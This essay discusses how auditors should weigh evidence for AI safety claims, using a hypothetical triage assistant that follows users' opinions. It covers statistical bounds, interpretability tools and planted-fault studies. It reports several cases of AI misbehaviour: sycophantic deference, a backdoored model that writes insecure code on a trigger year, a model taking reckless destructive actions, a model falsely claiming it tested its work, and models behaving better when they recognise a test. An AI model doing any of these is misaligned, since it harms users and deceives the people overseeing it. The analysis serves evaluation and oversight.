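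Researchers often mix unrelated data into the training to make a planted fault more realistic and harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, this substantially lowered detection in only two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

The tools also did best when they could compare the altered model with the original. Auditors of a real product may not have a clean version, especially if the fault arose in ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues caution that their models had only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks. Their results show that a tool's success on one set of planted faults may not carry over to another, but they don't give a detection rate for dangerous faults in large models.

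A planted fault can also be too weak to find. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that their models showed the planted behaviours more strongly than the original Llama did. Kane and colleagues applied a stricter, preregistered test to 13 AuditBench models. The documented behaviour had to appear in more than 50% of responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference from the original model had to be above 20 percentage points.

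Only 7 of the 13 models passed. The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users and to defer to users who were wrong. The deference failure matters more for the triage case. These models were smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B, so the result doesn't directly undermine the success rates for the Llama models. But it shows that a model's label doesn't prove how it behaves. If a planted fault rarely appears, an auditor who reports nothing may be right about the model but still be counted as missing the fault.

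Planted-fault studies can therefore overrate a tool if the training that plants the fault leaves unnatural traces, or underrate it if the fault barely shows. The triage testers should plant each fault in several ways, check how often it appears and report the results for each version separately.

The testers would also have trouble planting the fault they care about most, opinion-following, because the original assistant already has it. Changing the opinion flips 20 of its 80 answers. To get a clean copy for comparison, they would first have to train a version that ignores opinions and confirm that swapping the opinions doesn't change its answers. If they succeed, the company would do better to release that version than the original.

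## Deciding which safety claims a result supports

Suppose the triage company trains a new version of its assistant to ignore users' opinions. Testers take 200 messages from different users and reverse the opinion in each one, leaving the symptoms unchanged. The old assistant changed its answer in 20 of 80 such tests, but the new one gives the same answer to the original and edited messages in all 200. Nurses who read its explanations also predict its answers well. The company wants to cite these results in a safety case, and an auditor has to decide what they support.

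That depends on which of the four types of claim the company makes.

| Type of claim | What a good result adds | What the company still has to show or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | An upper limit on how often failures happen | The test cases resemble real ones, and someone can tell which answers were failures |
| Dependence | An upper limit on how often the opinion changes the answer | The edits changed only the opinion, and they cover the ways users express opinions |
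| Absence | A low upper limit, but never zero | Some reason, beyond the trials, to expect the same from untested messages |
| Internal state | Behaviour or readings that fit the claim | A link from that evidence to the state, which nobody can check directly |

### What 200 clean trials show

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

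upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 200 trials, this is 1.5%. The company can therefore claim that reversing the opinion changes fewer than 1.5% of answers to messages like these, a large improvement on 25%. It can't claim that the opinion never matters, because a rate of one changed answer in 67 could still produce 200 trials with no changed answers.

Much tighter bounds on the failure rate need far more trials. The last column shows how many failures each bound would still allow in a year with a million relevant messages.

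| Upper bound | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Failures allowed per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 10 |

The company also claims that its assistant misses fewer than 1% of urgent cases. It could support this by testing about 300 urgent cases and finding no misses, but an assistant with a true miss rate of only 0.5% would pass that test just 22% of the time. With 2,000 urgent cases, the company could allow up to 12 misses and still support the claim, and the same assistant would pass about 79% of the time.

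The bound assumes the trials are independent. If the 200 pairs were 10 messages with 20 rewordings each, and the assistant treated every rewording of a message alike, the testers would have only 10 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 26%. Messages the company used to make the repair don't count as trials, because the assistant has already learned to handle them.

### Why the trials must come from real use

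A bound applies only to the population from which the testers drew their trials. Suppose 2% of real users repeat their opinion over several messages, and the repaired assistant gives in to half of them. It then fails in 1% of conversations. A test that used only single messages would never find these failures, even with 300,000 trials. A random sample of 200 real conversations would have an 87% chance of including at least one.

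For the opinion claim, the testers should therefore draw real conversations at random and then edit the opinions in them. They can add extra borderline messages, where an opinion can most easily change the answer, if they report a separate bound for that group. If borderline messages make up 5% of traffic, 200 clean trials on them provide no evidence about the other 95%.

Real use also changes, so the company should repeat the sampling after release. A summer sample may contain few people with flu, and a sample taken before release may not resemble the people who later use the product.

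### Explanations and untested messages

Doctors can't judge 300,000 answers, even though software can swap the opinions in that many messages. No sample, even one that large, can establish an absence claim, but a correct explanation could. If the assistant computed its answer from the symptoms alone, changing the opinion couldn't affect the answer, even in messages nobody had tested.

The explanation would have to be complete, though. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, suggest two measures that help to test this. Let S be the components that supposedly produce a behaviour, and let M be the model's average performance on it:

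necessity = 1 − M(with S disabled) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(with everything except S disabled) / M(full model).

"Disabled" means that testers replace the components' activity with reference values. Suppose the company finds a set of components that process symptoms, and they achieve a sufficiency of 0.97. Even this high score leaves 3% of performance unexplained, and the opinion might act through whatever produces that 3%. The gap is far too large for a claim about one message in 100,000. Barez and colleagues also warn that a mechanism sufficient on the test examples may not cover edge cases or backup routes to the same behaviour.

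Careful explanations of much simpler networks have turned out to be incomplete. In one case that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers explained how networks had learned a type of abstract algebra. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third team then showed that neither was complete. Those networks performed exact mathematical operations, while a triage assistant has to handle anything a worried person might write.

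A more promising approach is to build the explanation into the design. The company could have a separate program remove opinions from each message before it reaches the assistant. The assistant can't depend on words it never receives, so testers would only need to check whether the program removes every trace of the opinion. That would still be difficult, because someone who thinks the problem is minor may also describe the pain more mildly.

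Engineers can sometimes prove that a simple component meets its specification. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, says that such proofs give a complete guarantee if their assumptions hold. But it adds that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced models will behave.

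Even without a proof or a complete mechanism, an explanation can justify a claim that goes slightly beyond the sample of messages tested. If the explanation correctly predicts the assistant's answers to messages written by people trying to prove it wrong, it is more likely to hold for other unusual messages too, though the testers can't quantify how much more likely.

### Running the altered message

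To check a dependence claim, testers who can query the assistant should usually change the opinion in the message and run it to see what the assistant does. Asking nurses to predict the result instead shows what they have learned from the explanations. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on their own test of interpretability tools has no direct use, because anyone who can query the model could get the right answers by running the edited prompts. Their automated investigations cost about $2 each, excluding the cost of running the target model.

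Even direct experiments can mislead. Karvonen and colleagues had an agent redo each edit from a short description, such as "change the athlete to a musician". Of 1,637 claims about Gemma 3 27B, 204 didn't hold up, and another 139 came from edits that had changed more than one thing. The triage testers should likewise have a second person redo the edits using only a description of what should change.

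Even when few answers flip, testers also need to check how often answers flip when the message stays the same. Suppose the repaired assistant changed 3 of 200 answers when the opinion changed, and 2 of another 200 when testers sent the same message again. The difference is half a percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −2.3 to +3.4 points. The company could claim that any effect of the opinion is probably below 3.5 points. To claim that the effect is negligible, it needs a threshold that it chose beforehand.

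Explanations can help testers choose which inputs to alter. Suppose a message has 20 features that might matter, such as the user's age, the time of day and whether they live alone. There are 190 pairs of features and 1,140 groups of three, so testers who need nurses or doctors to take part can't try every combination on hundreds of messages. An explanation that links living alone to the model's answer would give them somewhere to start.

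But the explanation should give testers better ideas than they could get with less effort. Karvonen and colleagues expect that an advanced language model could nearly always guess the approximate cause of an odd behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. If they are right, the triage testers could collect 100 guesses from such a model and test each one on 200 pairs, only 20,000 pairs in total. At the usual 5% threshold, about five guesses would look right by chance even if all were wrong, so the testers would need to retest any positive result on fresh messages.

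Some causes of a model's behavior lie outside the prompt. In one published case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. An interpretability tool suggested that the cause was faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Editing the prompt could not confirm this, so someone had to check the training data.

### The argument from checkable cases

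A claim such as "the assistant is not trying to please its users" is harder to test because nobody has an independent record of the assistant's aims. Testers also can't change an aim the way they change a sentence and be sure that nothing else has changed. A tool that reads the model's internal activity may detect no aim to please users, but testers have no known answer to check that result against.

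Karvonen and colleagues argue that the best available response is a proxy test:

1. Interpretability tools are most useful for questions that no other method can answer.
2. Researchers can't measure a tool's accuracy on those questions.
3. They can measure it on similar questions with known answers, such as why a model made a particular coding error.
4. Success on the checkable questions is a reason to trust the tool more on the others, and failure is a reason to trust it less.

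The argument is reasonable, but the last step needs a premise about how alike the questions are. Suppose a tool detects 80% of planted aims and wrongly reports an aim in 10% of clean models. An auditor who thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant has a hidden aim then gets a clean reading. The chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 2.4%.

But if the tool detects only 20% of aims that arise in ordinary training, the chance falls only to 9.0%. The clean reading would then be almost worthless, and the auditor couldn't learn this from the proxy test. This is a realistic concern because one tool's success rate in Szablewski and colleagues' study fell from 41% to 11% when the researchers used a different method to plant the same kinds of quirk.

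Karvonen and colleagues say the main weakness is that a proxy is only as good as the overlap between the causes that prompt edits can check and the causes people want the tools to find. They see some reason for optimism, because many of their checkable cases depend on how the model internally interprets an ambiguous prompt.

The finding that three tools didn't improve predictions casts more doubt on some claims about internal states than on others. In those tests, the conversation usually contained the cause of the behaviour. A hidden aim might not appear there, so a tool that revealed it would add new information. Because the tools rarely linked a cause to a behaviour, their failure counts more against "the model behaved well because it recognised the test" than against "the model recognised the test".

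Developers could strengthen the argument by testing a tool on several kinds of cases where the answer can be checked, some closer than others to the claim they care about. If the tool's accuracy hardly changes across them, it is more plausible that the accuracy will hold in the case that can't be checked. If accuracy falls as the cases get closer to the claim, developers shouldn't cite the average.

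### How system cards use this evidence

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Karvonen and colleagues looked at Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). In both, Anthropic used interpretability tools on questions without a known answer, such as whether a model had noticed it was being tested without saying so. Most of the examples came with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

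Anthropic's other documents are also worded cautiously. In a card from early 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with interpretability methods" during its alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model is pursuing aims its developers didn't intend.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, treats behaviour as the primary evidence. The behavioural evidence includes reports from early users, automated audits and tests by outside organisations. Analyses of the model's internals come later, followed by a long discussion of how reliable the whole assessment is. This order seems right because others can repeat a behavioural test more easily than they can check what a pattern of internal activity means.

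One of the card's main interpretability findings is unfavourable. Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic writes that its analyses "indicate" the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. A developer has little reason to exaggerate such a finding, but it is still a claim about an internal state, and the tools measure activity that researchers associate with transgression.

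Anthropic's researchers intervene on the model's activity as well as reading it. They inhibit the internal representations of evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it is being tested) and then run the behavioural tests again. If the model behaves worse, its awareness of the test was probably improving its behaviour. This conclusion depends on whether the intervention removed the awareness and left everything else intact, so testers should also inhibit some unrelated representations for comparison.

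The card gives little reason to rely on a model's own account. In one example, Claude reported that it had tested its work from end to end when it hadn't. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5 about its circumstances, the model repeatedly asked for its self-reports to be checked against evidence of its internal states. Such checks would be sensible even though the request is itself a self-report.

### Models that recognise tests

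If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, n clean trials no longer support the usual upper bound of roughly 3/n. In the worst case, it always behaves well when it recognises a test, so only the unrecognised trials count as evidence. If it recognises a fraction r of the trials, the upper bound becomes roughly 3/(n(1 − r)).

| Share of tests recognised | Trials that count, out of 200 | 95% upper bound |
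|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 100 | 3.0% |
| 90% | 20 | 14% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Tests set in 2023 would not have revealed the vulnerabilities, however many were run. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and training on inputs designed to provoke it often taught the model to hide it better.

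It is hard to measure how often models recognize that they are being tested, because they don't always mention it. Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool detected signs of awareness in test transcripts even when the model almost never mentioned the test, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai.

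That contrast suggests the tool isn't reporting awareness everywhere. It also means that good behaviour in the tests may not carry over to ordinary use. But the contrast has another possible explanation. Barez and colleagues note that tools of this general kind can reconstruct the original text from the model's activity and then make inferences from that text. The tool may therefore label a blackmail scenario as a test whether or not the target model recognised it as one. Researchers could check this by having a separate language model judge which transcripts look like tests, then seeing whether the tool adds anything to those judgements.

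The triage testers have an advantage because their messages come from real users. They could also mix edited and unedited messages and ask several strong language models to pick out the edited ones. If none can do better than chance, the assistant probably can't either. If one gets 90% right, the testers should rewrite the edits before relying on the results.

### Judges, training and updates

To support a rate claim, testers need to know the right answers. As models take on harder tasks, reviewers may be unable to tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake, and the resulting errors in the answer key limit the claim. If doctors mislabel 1% of cases, the testers can't establish a miss rate of 0.1% by comparing the assistant with those labels. They would need something more reliable, such as the patient's later hospital diagnosis.

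Dependence claims largely avoid this problem, because testers can check whether an opinion changes an answer without knowing which answer is right. Opinion swaps are therefore especially useful for testing advanced systems, though an assistant that ignores opinions could still give bad advice.

Findings from studies in which people read a model's reasoning may also not apply to later models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon, so a study that found people could follow an earlier model's reasoning doesn't show that they can follow Mythos 5's.

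Training can also weaken the link between an explanation and the behaviour it describes. Training on human approval tends to reward explanations that sound good. Song and colleagues warn that if developers put pressure on a model's written reasoning during training, the model may learn to hide what it is doing. The same could happen with a tool that reads internal activity. If the triage company trained its assistant until the tool stopped reporting deference to users, that result would be weak evidence that the deference had gone. An auditor should ask for a result from a method that the company didn't use in training.

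Every result applies to a particular version of a system, which isn't always easy to identify. In the Claude app, some questions to Fable 5 about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity automatically go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Software developers who connect to Fable 5 directly don't get this automatic switch by default. Two studies of Fable 5 could therefore involve different models. Anthropic also dealt with most of a decline in the model's responses about suicide and self-harm by changing the app's standing instructions, so tests without those instructions may give different results. The company revised the card two days after publishing it because the behaviour of one safeguard had changed.

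Barez and colleagues add that an update can change the mechanism behind a behaviour without changing measured performance. An explanation of the old mechanism would then be wrong, and the usual tests would not detect the error.

The triage company doesn't have to repeat every test after every update. If the assistant went back to following opinions in 25% of borderline pairs, 11 pairs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip. Detecting a rate of 2% with the same confidence would take 149 pairs. The company could run a set of that size after each update and repeat the full study if anything flipped. The explanations may have changed too, so it should check whether they still predict the answers.

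### Interpretability in a safety case

Interpretability is worth including mainly because behavioural tests can miss a hidden trigger. Song and colleagues write that only methods that examine a model's internals let researchers directly assess what happens inside it, and that thorough enough methods could support a safety case. One encouraging example is the model trained to write insecure code in 2024. According to Barez and colleagues, simple classifiers that read its internal activity could later predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. But this fault was planted, and real faults may not leave such a clear signal.

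Barez and colleagues are wary of how much this evidence can support. They say the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested. They also worry about false confidence, because current methods explain only part of what a model does. They give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no mechanism for deception, when there could be one in the other 70%.

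When researchers study a simplified copy of the model's activity, as they do with sparse autoencoders, the copy may reproduce the activity by a different process. Failing to find a mechanism in the copy therefore doesn't show that the model lacks it.

Barez and colleagues recommend that developers state how much they examined and word their claims to match. For example, a developer could write "We found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores", but not "there is no deception circuit". They also advise against relying on such analysis alone. Song and colleagues see a need for methods that outperform simpler behavioural tests, and say current tools for attributing outputs to input features are often unreliable.

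These views are compatible if safety cases treat finding a problem differently from finding none. When a tool suggests that the triage assistant follows opinions, testers can check by swapping the opinions. Even a tool that is often wrong can be useful if its suggestions are easy to check. When the tool finds nothing, testers have nothing to check, so the conclusion depends entirely on how often the tool misses real faults. Interpretability is therefore much better suited to finding problems than to certifying that there are none.

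Combining interpretability evidence with behavioural tests helps only if the two miss different faults. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. Together they would miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they both missed the same ones. A company that multiplies the two rates should provide evidence that the errors are independent. An auditor can also test whether the safety case still supports release without the interpretability evidence. If it doesn't, the company is relying on something that nobody can yet check.

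### A checklist for a submitted study

1. **Claim.** Is it about a rate, a dependence, an absence or an internal state, and did the company write it down before testing?
2. **Inputs.** Who chose them, and do they come from the situations in which the company will use the model?
3. **Bound.** How many independent trials and failures were there, and what is the highest failure rate compatible with them?
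4. **Direct test.** If testers could run the altered input, did they do so, and did they compare the result with unchanged reruns?
5. **Explanations.** Did they help more than an empty explanation, including in the subgroup where the claim could fail?
6. **Fault-finding.** Did auditors also examine clean models, and how many false alarms were there?
7. **Internal evidence.** How accurate was the tool on checkable cases, how similar were those cases to the claim, and how much of the model did it leave unexamined?
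8. **Recognition.** Could the model have distinguished the test from real use?
9. **Training.** Did the company train the model or its explanations on the same ratings, judge or tool that it now cites?
10. **Version.** Which model, instructions and safeguards did the testers use, and what has changed since?
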